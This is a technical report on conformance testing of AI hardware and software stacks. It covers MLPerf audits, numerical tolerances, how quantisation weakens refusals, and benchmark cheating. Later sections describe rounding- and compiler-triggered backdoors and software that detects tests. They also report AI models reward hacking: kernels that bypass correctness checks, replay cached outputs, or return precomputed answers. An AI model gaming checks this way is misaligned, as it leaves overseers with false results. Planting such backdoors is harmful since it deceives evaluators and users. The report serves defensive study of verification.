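Each MLPerf submitter must review at least one other submission. The organisers rank submissions by the number of results and pair neighbours in the ranking. Reviewers can read the submitted code as well as the logs, so they have much more information than Khronos's reviewers. A reviewer who objects must identify the lines at fault and the rule they break. If discussion doesn't settle the objection, the submitters vote, and a company may vote on its own submission. MLPerf defends this by arguing that the committee balances competing interests because rivals sit on it.

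The code that reviewers see may not include the driver. A submission for a product already on sale can use closed software that customers can obtain, and the submitter need only give its name and version. Under the rules, the seriousness of a problem also depends on its effect on speed. The committee can excuse an error that changes performance by less than 2%, and after publication a member can challenge a result only if the correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. These thresholds are reasonable for a speed contest, but a leak between users might not affect speed.

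Some submissions also undergo an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, gets remote access to the system and spends at least four hours on it. The auditor checks that the hardware, driver and other software match what the company declared, then repeats chosen benchmarks and expects speeds within 2% of the originals. To check for cached answers, the auditor may ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that actually runs the damaged model should be about as fast as before but give bad answers, so if the answers stay good, they probably come from a cache.

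The company must also show that its software can speed up other models, or altered versions of the benchmark's models, to rule out shortcuts that work only for the benchmark. The standard of evidence is lower for this requirement, because the guidelines accept developer blog posts as one kind of proof. The auditor can choose to run further tests.

Results that pass review can appear as verified MLPerf scores. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes other scores to label them "unverified". The scheme is still growing. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported on a new round in September 2026, and by November Nvidia (2026) was advertising results from version 1.0 of a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. MLCommons (2026) planned to let companies submit to Endpoints at any time, while keeping peer review and audits. It also supplies a program that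 automatically checks each submission against some of the rules.

The Zhihan Jiang who wrote the audit guidelines appears to be the one who co-wrote Nvidia's announcement. This overlap shows how much the scheme depends on the companies it examines, but it is not a sign of foul play, since few people outside the vendors know these systems well enough to write such a document. An MLPerf score also describes only one system at the time of the run, so services already in use need other checks, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi Vendor Verifier.

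### Kubernetes AI conformance

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, launched its AI conformance programme in November 2025. Kubernetes already had a conformance programme, but customers who moved AI workloads between cloud platforms still found that each platform handled accelerators differently. *Advancing Kubernetes AI Conformance* gives the aim as "Write once, run anywhere". Kuo, Tang and Fahlandt, who wrote it, all work for companies that offer Kubernetes products or services.

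The programme centres on a checklist for each Kubernetes version. For every requirement, the vendor enters a status, evidence and any notes. The checklist marks compulsory requirements MUST and recommendations SHOULD. In version 1.35, a platform must support dynamic resource allocation, an interface through which a program can request a particular kind of accelerator, and should provide a verifiable way to manage drivers and runtimes. Other items cover preventing containers from using accelerators that Kubernetes has not assigned to them, and publishing each accelerator's utilisation and memory use.

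These items come closer to covering isolation and reporting than the numerical suites do. However, a vendor can show that a container can access only its own GPU without showing that the GPU's local memory was empty when the container received it, and can show that a usage meter exists without showing that its readings are accurate. Vendors do most of the assessment themselves. Kuo and colleagues listed automated tests as a next step, along with requirements for inference in version 1.36 and possibly for agents in 1.37.

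Nvidia's *AI-Conformance Inference Stack* (March 2026) gives an idea of what such tests may look like. It is Nvidia's own test set for a bundle of 16 components meant to satisfy the programme on Amazon's cloud, and it checks that each component is installed and healthy. Some services, including the one that installs the driver, should run on every GPU machine, but the basic check for them passes once at least one copy is ready. A separate check covers the overall state of Nvidia's GPU software. No test sends a prompt to a model or compares an answer, so a platform could pass even if every chip in it returned slightly wrong numbers.

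### What fuzzing finds

Independent researchers test AI compilers mostly by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many test programs. Donaldson and colleagues used a similar method on graphics compilers, but neural networks are harder to generate. Operations fit together only if the arrays they exchange have compatible shapes, and a random network can quickly produce infinities or undefined values, which make any comparison of outputs useless.

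NNSmith, a fuzzer from the University of Illinois and New York University, deals with both problems. It uses a constraint solver to choose shapes that fit, then adjusts the inputs and weights step by step until the values stay in a sensible range. It runs each network through the compiler and an ordinary framework, and a difference in the outputs suggests a bug. By the time the paper appeared in 2023, the team had found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and developers had confirmed 58 of them.

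In 2025 researchers led from Tianjin University had even more success by reusing the thousands of tests that developers of AI frameworks had already written for individual operations. They converted these tests into small models and gave them to the front ends of TVM, TensorRT and OpenVINO, Intel's inference toolkit. They reported 170 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed or fixed 90. The team has since started testing the later stages of compilation. It builds new tests around those that compiler developers wrote for particular optimisations, and uses language models to extract hardware-specific optimisations from documentation.

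These totals don't show which compiler is safest, because they depend on how long the researchers looked and how they counted related faults. Many of the bugs are crashes, which are easy to notice. Still, each study found dozens of faults that the vendors' own test suites had missed, in software that people were already using.

### Why well-tested compilers still ship bugs

Roune, who has worked on AI compilers at Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Facebook, considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any AI compiler. But the approximate top-k routine that caused Anthropic's trouble was new and evidently hadn't been tested enough. It sometimes produced wrong results without raising an error, which Roune considers the worst kind of compiler fault. Unlike a constant failure, such a fault may pass every test before release and reach customers.

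Many bugs can go undiscovered, as happened on another, unnamed team. Roune spent about two months making tests easier to write and built a fuzzer that turned one existing test into about 20 harder ones. After two weeks, the manager remarked that Roune had found more bugs than the whole team had in the previous year. For a few weeks, the engineers did little but fix them. The project looked worse than before, and a company that judges its teams by known bugs would have penalised this one for testing more thoroughly. Customers' bug reports then fell sharply.

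Cost also limits testing. During the development of TPUv2, XLA's test machines would have ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers, ignoring their lower-precision arithmetic, and the team still wanted more. Elsewhere, according to Roune, expensive accelerators often sit idle for 99% of a test run while cheap CPUs prepare inputs and check outputs. The tests then take so long that engineers skip them or stop adding new ones.

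Roune is also sceptical of safety certificates and, having been through a certification process, doubts that it would have led to any of these improvements. Much of the work was listing possible bugs and documenting a test for each, so a team that thinks of fewer bugs has an easier time. This is one engineer's experience, and a good assessor might add to the list. But LeftoverLocals exposed the same weakness in the Khronos tests.

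### Coverage of the four groups of behaviour

Fidelity is the only group that most of the suites cover. Several check that software rejects invalid input, but this is a small part of fault handling and excludes silent errors from faulty hardware. TEST06, which compares a token count with the actual output, is the closest to a test of truthful reporting. None of the suites is known to test whether one user's data remains in memory for the next user, or whether a chip enforces a limit on its use. In the table, a dash marks a group for which a suite has no known test or requirement.

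| Suite | Fidelity | Isolation | Fault handling | Reporting or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRT ATS | Outputs against CPU code | — | — | — |
| Android neural-network tests | Outputs against expected answers | — | Rejection of invalid models | — |
| ONNX backend tests | Outputs against expected answers | — | — | — |
| TOSA conformance tests | Outputs against Arm's reference model | — | Some invalid operations | — |
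| WebNN tests | Outputs against expected answers | — | Rejection of invalid models | — |
| PyTorch and XLA test suites | Outputs, often against CPU results | — | Some invalid inputs | — |
| MLPerf Inference | Total accuracy scores and checks for cheating | — | — | Token counts for some language models |
| Kubernetes AI conformance | — | Access to assigned accelerators, mostly self-assessed | — | Presence of usage metrics, but not their accuracy |

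## How close must two numerical results be to count as the same?

Most tests of AI chips accept an output within a set tolerance of a trusted answer. The tolerance must allow for harmless rounding differences between chips while excluding changes that matter to users. For language models, no single tolerance does both well, because a very small error can change a word, and the size of an error is a poor guide to whether a model will still refuse dangerous requests.

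### Why correct chips disagree

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101.

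*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect on real chips with a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of its entries, or 10,000 × 0.0001, which should equal 1. Nvidia's A100 gave 0.99999994 and its H100 gave 0.99999905. In 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's answer is the closest possible number below 1, and the H100's is 16 steps below 1. The answers differ because the chips ran different kernels, which grouped the intermediate sums differently, not because either chip is faulty. A test with a tolerance of one millionth would pass both chips, but a tolerance of one ten-millionth would fail the H100.

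Kernels add in different orders because each splits long sums into blocks that the chip can process in parallel, and the fastest split depends on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used an automatic tuner to choose the fastest settings for nine typical matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The tuner chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of the nine. Repeating the search on one chip changed one of the nine choices, because some candidates were almost equally fast. Results can also differ because tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix multiplication on Nvidia GPUs, round intermediate sums in ways that vary between generations and that Nvidia does not document.

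Even a single chip can give different answers to the same prompt, because runtimes process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how kernels split their sums. A user who repeats a prompt may therefore get a different answer because the server has become busier. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

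*BlockLock* (2026) studied 1,316 test conditions and found that ordinary batching reproduced the same text only 52.59% of the time. Answers also varied on an H100 that processed one request at a time, because PyTorch automatically chose the kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Once the researchers restricted that choice, every run matched.

### Three grades of equivalence

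Chen and colleagues define three standards for a compiled model, which apply equally to a change of chip or runtime. M(x) is again the original model's scores on input x, C(x) is the compiled model's scores, and X is the set of all possible inputs.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every x in X. All the scores are identical on every input.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in X. The scores may differ, but the top choice is always the same.
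- Observable decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite sample of X. The top choice is the same on the inputs that somebody has tried.

Every combination of compiler and hardware showed tiny deviations, between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, so all of them failed the first standard but met the third. Users mostly care about the second standard, which no finite test can establish.

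A tolerance relaxes semantic equivalence by requiring only that each score in C(x) be within some distance τ of the matching score in M(x), usually on a sample of inputs. Meeting the tolerance does not guarantee the same decision, even on those inputs.

### How an acceptable error changes an answer

Suppose a test allows each score to be off by 0.05. On the reference system, a model about to answer a dangerous request gives the token "cannot" a score of 12.40 and the token "can" a score of 12.36. The chip under test gives them 12.37 and 12.39. Both scores are off by 0.03, so the chip passes, but the model now picks "can". If every score may move by τ, the top choice is guaranteed to stay the same only when its lead is greater than 2τ. Here the lead had to be more than 0.10, and it was 0.04.

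A language model chooses one token at a time, and each token influences the ones after it, so one changed choice can alter the rest of an answer. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens with three small models answering mathematics and science questions. They always took the highest-scoring token to avoid deliberate randomness. At about 1% of positions, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other, so the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Moving the model to another type of GPU typically changed the gap between the two scores by 0.063.

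These figures are enough for a rough estimate. If near-ties are spread evenly, at about 1% of positions for every 0.1 of gap, then about 0.63% of positions have a gap smaller than 0.063. Only half of the changes go in the direction that narrows the gap, so the chance p that a given token flips is about 0.3%. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ,

or roughly 60% for 300 tokens and 95% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 31% and 100% of questions produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs.

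More precise arithmetic helps but does not remove the problem. LayerCast, an earlier method that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, cut the share of questions that produced different text to 0.51% or less. Because near-ties are spread so evenly, making the errors ten times smaller reduces flips about tenfold, but flips stop entirely only when the results agree exactly.

Testers can also mistake a careless setup for a hardware difference. Llama 3.2, one of the models tested, normally receives the current date in its instructions. When test runs continued past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs, so the researchers used the same date in every run.

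Total scores can hide many changed decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, before and after rounding their weights to fewer bits. If m is the original model's margin between the two answers and σ is the typical size of the rounding noise, the paper estimates the chance of a reversed judgment as

P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to the noise gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin three times as large gives about 0.1%. Rounding one 7-billion-parameter judge to four bits changed 6.37% of its judgments, but its accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

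Tolerance tests can still find cruder faults. Louloudakis planted errors in the GPU code of image classifiers and found that faulty conditional statements and drastic changes to the number format considerably affected the predictions.

### Backdoors that depend on rounding

Near-ties are rare in ordinary use, but someone who controls a model can create them on purpose or exploit rounding differences in other ways. Testing a model before compilation may reveal little of this. Chen and colleagues built backdoored models using six image classifiers, three compilers, a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of images.

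Two text classifiers gave similar results, with the trigger working 99% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers aimed a backdoor at one combination of compiler and device. It worked on 99.8% of images there and only at chance level on the five other combinations. A test laboratory that used a different compiler from the operator's could therefore miss the backdoor.

Nobody had tampered with the 31 popular models with natural triggers, so they show that ordinary compilation can break decision equivalence. They are weaker evidence of a practical danger, because the researchers needed full access to each model to find its trigger, and the triggers covered fairly large parts of an image.

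Further training cut the success rate of the planted backdoors from about 100% to between 5% and 24% on the three models tested, but natural triggers remained. Chen and colleagues also considered formal proofs about compilers, but existing proofs mainly deal with logic errors, not rounding.

Möller and colleagues altered models so that the answer to one chosen image depended on which GPU ran the model. They tested three vision models on five Nvidia setups: an H100, an A100, an A100 partitioned for several users, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts with randomly chosen images. The success rate was above 94% for every pair, except when ResNet-18 ran on the two A100 setups. There the results were identical to the last bit, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

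A harder version of the attack had to change the answer on one GPU and leave it correct on all the others. It worked in 64% to 99% of attempts. The attack was less reliable against several images at once and ineffective against more than four.

Möller and colleagues tried four defences. Small random changes to the input had no effect until they became fairly large. Changing the batch size stopped some backdoors completely and left others untouched. Running a 32-bit model partly in lower precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%. A little extra training on clean data worked best, with a single step leaving 6% of the backdoors in one model and less than 1% in the other two. But extra training changes the model that the developer evaluated, so somebody would have to evaluate it again.

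The study covers only vision models and one manufacturer's GPUs. Möller and colleagues consider the restriction to one manufacturer conservative, because chips from different manufacturers also run different software, so their results should differ more. Neither study shows that the same attacks work on a large chatbot. In both studies, the attacker supplied the model but not the chip or the compiler.

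Möller and colleagues' attack is probably the harder of the two to detect with a conformance test. Even a tester who happened to try the chosen image might see two sets of scores that agreed within any reasonable tolerance. Comparing decisions as well as scores would reveal the problem, but only on that image and the right pair of chips.

### Does the stack change what a model refuses?

Quantisation, or storing numbers in fewer bits, has the largest measured effect. It makes models cheaper to run, and users often download a quantised copy made by someone other than the developer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12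 to 68 percentage points. They included seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by more than eight points. With a common five-bit format, refusals changed by less than three points in every model. AI judges labelled the answers, but using a second judge did not change any of the dangerous cases.

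Quantisation does not always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested four-bit copies of three small chat models. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% as a four-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the four-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced more harmful continuations than the original. An AI judge put the increase at 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels showed a 19-point increase, but with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change.

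Kaya then asked whether any error as large as the rounding error would have had the same effect. Shuffled or random errors of that size sometimes moved the refusal rate by several points in either direction, but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated change in behaviour. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which is a serious problem for tolerances because they limit only the size of an error. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted the change in behaviour. The format that most damaged Qwen2.5 3B's general ability did not change its refusals.

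Single answers are also poor evidence. By Kaya's measure of ability, eight-bit copies were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the changes roughly cancelled out. Kaya recommends comparing each copy with its original on the same prompts, and including a nearly identical copy as a control to show how much change to expect from noise.

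A runtime can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. To save memory, many runtimes quantise the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this on 11 models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. With a four-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse. Qwen2.5 7B was far more fragile, and in vLLM one eight-bit cache format reversed 30.3% of its refusals, compared with 7.1% for a more precise eight-bit format.

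No setting saved memory and was safe for every model. Qwen2.5 7B broke down with a six-bit cache, while Gemma 2 9B held up until the cache was down to two bits. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each model represents refusal internally. Their repair procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and recovers up to 97% of the lost refusals, so the damage is often avoidable once someone has tested for it. A vendor could lower the cache's precision at busy times to save money, and verifying the weights file would not detect the change.

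Batch size matters much less. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first found that changing the batch size altered 0.51% of automatic safety labels on three small models, compared with 0.14% of labels for general ability. A manual review of 63 suspicious cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the safety figure to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate of altered safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety answers were no more likely to change than others overall. Only one person reviewed the cases and most of the models were small, so these rates may not hold for large commercial systems.

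There is less evidence about hardware. Cooper and colleagues scored mathematics and science answers across GPUs, not refusals. Changing the GPU alters answers by changing the order of additions, as changing the batch size does, so the effect on refusals could be similarly small. It may be somewhat larger, because the text differed for most questions across GPUs, but in at most 25% of comparisons between different batches on the same GPU. Quantisation is therefore the first thing to test, followed by the batch settings and chips the operator uses.

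### Making results identical

One way to avoid needing a tolerance is to remove the rounding differences. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, regardless of how many other requests share the batch. If the chip, the software and the request stay the same, the answer should then be identical to the last bit. Any mismatch means that something has changed, such as the weights, the cache format or a kernel.

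The approach works well on a single type of chip. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3 8B. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to depend on the batch. Of those labels, 22 changed under standard vLLM and none changed in its batch-invariant mode.

Estimates of the overhead of batch-invariant text generation vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts it at about 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it as negligible for DeepSeek, which wrote its own kernels. The overhead therefore probably depends on how much engineering a company is willing to do. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead for services where only some customers need exact results. The runtime generates text with ordinary fast kernels, checks it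 with a fixed method, and goes back to correct any token that differs.

A new kernel can easily make results depend on the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 gave different results in different batches. When they added checks for this to the agents' development process, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed. Consistency across batches is a well-defined requirement that a conformance suite could adopt today, at least for language models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that nobody has evaluated an equivalent fix for image-generation models.

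Identical results can be wrong. A kernel with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time, and a quantised model can, on every run, answer the same requests that the original model refused. A verifier still needs a trusted result to compare against, which normally has to come from the same type of chip running the same software.

That last condition is hard to relax. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a small language model on two Nvidia GPUs of the same generation, with the same batch-invariant server and requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls. Most of these differences were harmless, since the study's conclusions did not change and accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. But a test that required identical text would have failed one of the two cards.

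Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions on one chip, but another chip may use a different kernel with a different order, and its tensor cores may round differently. Cooper and colleagues addressed both causes in the linear layers, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. In their kernels, the order depends only on the sizes of the matrices, and the arithmetic runs on simpler circuits that follow a published standard instead of on tensor cores. An A100, an L40S and an H100 produced bit-identical results in all seven test cases. Inference was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast, but the kernels can't use tensor cores, the fastest arithmetic hardware on the chip.

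Other parts of the model, including attention, still used each chip's usual kernels. In one set of mathematics questions, this changed one token out of 381,426. Cooper and colleagues call exact agreement between different manufacturers' chips an open problem. A verifier with an H100 could therefore check another H100 bit for bit if the operator used suitable kernels and disclosed its software. To check a TPU or an AMD chip, the verifier would need the same kind of chip or a method that allows for numerical noise, such as comparing many answers statistically.

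## Can a vendor's software recognise a test and behave differently outside it?

Comparing a chip's outputs with a trusted answer, whether exactly or statistically, works only if the software treats a tested input like any other. A vendor that controls the driver or compiler can make the software recognise a test and behave differently. Companies have done this for decades, and the best-documented cases involve graphics cards, diesel cars and processor benchmarks.

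### Graphics drivers and 3DMark03

Futuremark's 3DMark03 benchmark scored graphics cards by timing them on animated scenes. Reviewers and PC makers relied heavily on the score. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (May 2003) identified eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers recognised parts of the benchmark, mostly to do less work than it required.

The drivers looked for the benchmark's loading screen and for particular shaders. In one scene, they cut off the sky just outside the fixed camera's view. They also appeared to replace the water shader with a faster one of their own, which produced a similar but not identical picture. On some systems this more than doubled the frame rate early in the scene.

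Members of Futuremark's beta programme had a version of the benchmark with a movable camera. When they pointed it away from the usual view, they saw the sky end abruptly. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark, such as swapping two registers in a shader, that affected neither the picture nor the amount of work. The drivers stopped recognising the test, and the score of Nvidia's GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, so recognition had inflated it by 24%. A card from ATI, Nvidia's main rival, lost 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene, which ATI's driver had probably recognised.

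Futuremark imposed only light sanctions. It released a patched benchmark, and TechSpot reported that it had also withheld results from three other Nvidia drivers. McGuire (2003), in *3DMark03 Patch 330 Released*, complained that Nvidia faced no punishment. Eleven days after the audit, Futuremark called the driver's design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat" in a joint statement with Nvidia. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggested that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia, which had left the beta programme earlier that year and might now return.

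### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 whose emission controls worked fully only during official tests. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In an official test, the car runs in place on a dynamometer and follows a published pattern of speeds. Publishing the pattern makes the test fair and repeatable, but a manufacturer can also use it to recognise the test.

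In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software tracked the distance the car had travelled over time and compared it with up to ten stored profiles, each of which set upper and lower limits around one or more known test cycles. The car stayed in its clean mode while its journey fitted at least one profile, and switched to the dirtier mode once it fitted none. Some versions from 2014 also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, because a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

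The software in Volkswagen's engine computers assumed that a test was under way until something ruled it out. If it mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car ran cleanly for a while, but the opposite mistake could have exposed the scheme. Contag and colleagues found the detection code in 406 of the 924 software versions they analysed. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the computers, had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on. A company can therefore sell a product that recognises tests without having written the detection code.

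Official programmes missed Volkswagen's deception for years. American rules require carmakers to retest vehicles after sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a few dozen more each year, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Neither check found a problem, but researchers at West Virginia University did when they measured exhaust on the road for a study published in March 2014.

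According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations. The company also distributed a software update that improved the test detection, while claiming the update was for durability and emissions. Volkswagen admitted the scheme in September 2015. Besides the $4.3 billion in penalties, it agreed to settlements worth $15.7 billion over the cars, and to test its vehicles with the kind of portable equipment that had revealed the scheme. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees.

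### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes processor scores based on a set of real programs. Testers compile these programs before running the benchmark, often with the processor maker's own compiler. In 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a program that converts XML documents into other formats. The optimisation was too narrow to help much other software.

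Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported that the optimisation affected more than 2,600 results and raised the overall integer score by about 9%. SPEC did not explain in its notice how it found the optimisation, but the results contained a clue. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two similar Intel processors. The newer one, tested with a compiler that lacked the optimisation, was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on the XML program.

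SPEC attached a note to each affected result and refused to publish new results that used the optimisation, but it left the old scores in its database. Intel had removed the optimisation by then. Server makers such as xFusion had run many of the tests with the compiler Intel supplied, and may not have known about the optimisation. The ruling concerned speed, and SPEC did not allege that the compiled program gave wrong answers.

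### A compiler that acts on a kernel's name

Nvidia's software for AI contains a milder example. Code for an Nvidia GPU is compiled to PTX, an intermediate language, which a closed-source program called ptxas turns into machine code. A user of Triton, a language for writing kernels, noticed that one kernel gained 100 to 150 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) when its name contained "cutlass", the name of Nvidia's own library of matrix routines.

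Zhu (2025), in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, compared two copies of a matrix-multiplication kernel that differed only in their names. Their PTX instructions were identical, but their machine code differed. The copy with "cutlass" in its name contained 37 instructions of a type absent from the other, and it spread its memory loads among the arithmetic instead of grouping them. It also needed 214 registers, the chip's fastest storage, instead of 188. Zhu then found the word "cutlass" in the ptxas file and overwrote it, which switched the behaviour off for any project compiled with that copy of ptxas.

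The behaviour had mixed effects on speed. Zhu tested more than 15 projects on two GPUs, an RTX 3090 and an H100. One of the CUTLASS library's example programs ran 20% slower with the behaviour switched off. On the RTX 3090, the behaviour made the llama.cpp runtime just over 1% faster and generally didn't change the speed of Triton kernels. It slowed some other programs. Zhu also compiled many real projects with and without it, and their outputs passed the usual checks both ways.

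This optimisation is not evidence of deceit. Nvidia presumably knows that a certain arrangement of instructions suits its library, and uses the name as an easy way to identify the library's kernels. Still, the optimisation shows that a closed compiler in the AI stack can act on a name, and anyone can look up the names of the kernels in a public conformance suite. The word need not be in the part of the name that a programmer chooses. A user of Nvidia's forum had earlier seen the machine code change when a kernel gained an unused parameter whose type came from the CUTLASS library.

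### AI-written kernels that pass without doing the work

Software can also end up gaming a test without anyone intending it. Several groups have used language models to write fast kernels, automatically scoring each attempt on its speed and whether its output matches a reference. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced such a system and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the correctness check. The company confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), and blamed a flaw in its evaluation code that the system had learned to exploit.

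Later work found similar behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that the scoring system had already computed. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model in training earned rewards by copying the reference implementation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating, including programs that run a kernel but ignore its results. *LARK* (2026) reports that such tricks have produced fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times on KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks.

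*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark with several defences against cheating, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate in lower precision than the task required and convert the result back, which gave answers close enough to pass. Another 67 kernels saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed run.

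These cheats came from optimising hard against a fixed test, and nobody had to plan them. A vendor that uses AI to write its kernels could ship such a cheat without knowing it.

### Why more tests may not help

If software can't recognise a test, n random inputs have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ probability of catching a deviation that affects a share p of inputs. A million tests catch a one-in-a-million deviation 63% of the time, and three million catch it 95% of the time.

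Now suppose that the software recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly on those. Each test exposes the deviation with probability p(1 − r), so the chance of catching it becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

If r is 99%, a million tests have only about a 1% chance of succeeding, and the tester needs 100 million to bring the chance back to 63%. If r is 100%, the chance is zero however many tests the tester runs. The formula overstates the tester's chances, because it assumes that the software recognises each test separately. Software that recognises the laboratory's computer, or the first few tests of a known suite, can behave well for the whole session.

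Volkswagen's cars ran with weakened emissions controls in nearly all normal driving, but the official tests missed this because the software almost always recognised them. One road test that the software did not recognise could have revealed the problem. Preventing recognition would help much less against a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the backdoor would rarely activate even in a test the software did not recognise.

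### Making tests harder to recognise

Keeping the tests secret stops a vendor from storing a list of them. The EPA took a step towards this a week after accusing Volkswagen, when it warned manufacturers to expect driving cycles in addition to the standard ones, under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*).

Hidden tests have had some success with AI-written kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) checked kernels on four kinds of hidden input and measured their speed against a fairer baseline. After this, 453 kernels still appeared correct and faster than ordinary code, and an audit in which two AI models read the code confirmed only six of them as cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a study of more general programming tasks, found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating and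 that hidden tests added little. But such a judge needs to read the code, which testers of a closed driver usually can't access.

A secret test may also stop being secret once it has run on the vendor's software, so a laboratory would do better to generate new tests each time. Even new tests can have recognisable features. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X used a timer to keep its emission controls on for about as long as an official test lasts and then relax them. A new driving cycle of the usual length would not have revealed the change. Software could likewise distinguish a server that spends an hour multiplying random matrices from one that answers chatbot users. The test should therefore resemble ordinary use in its length and mix of requests.

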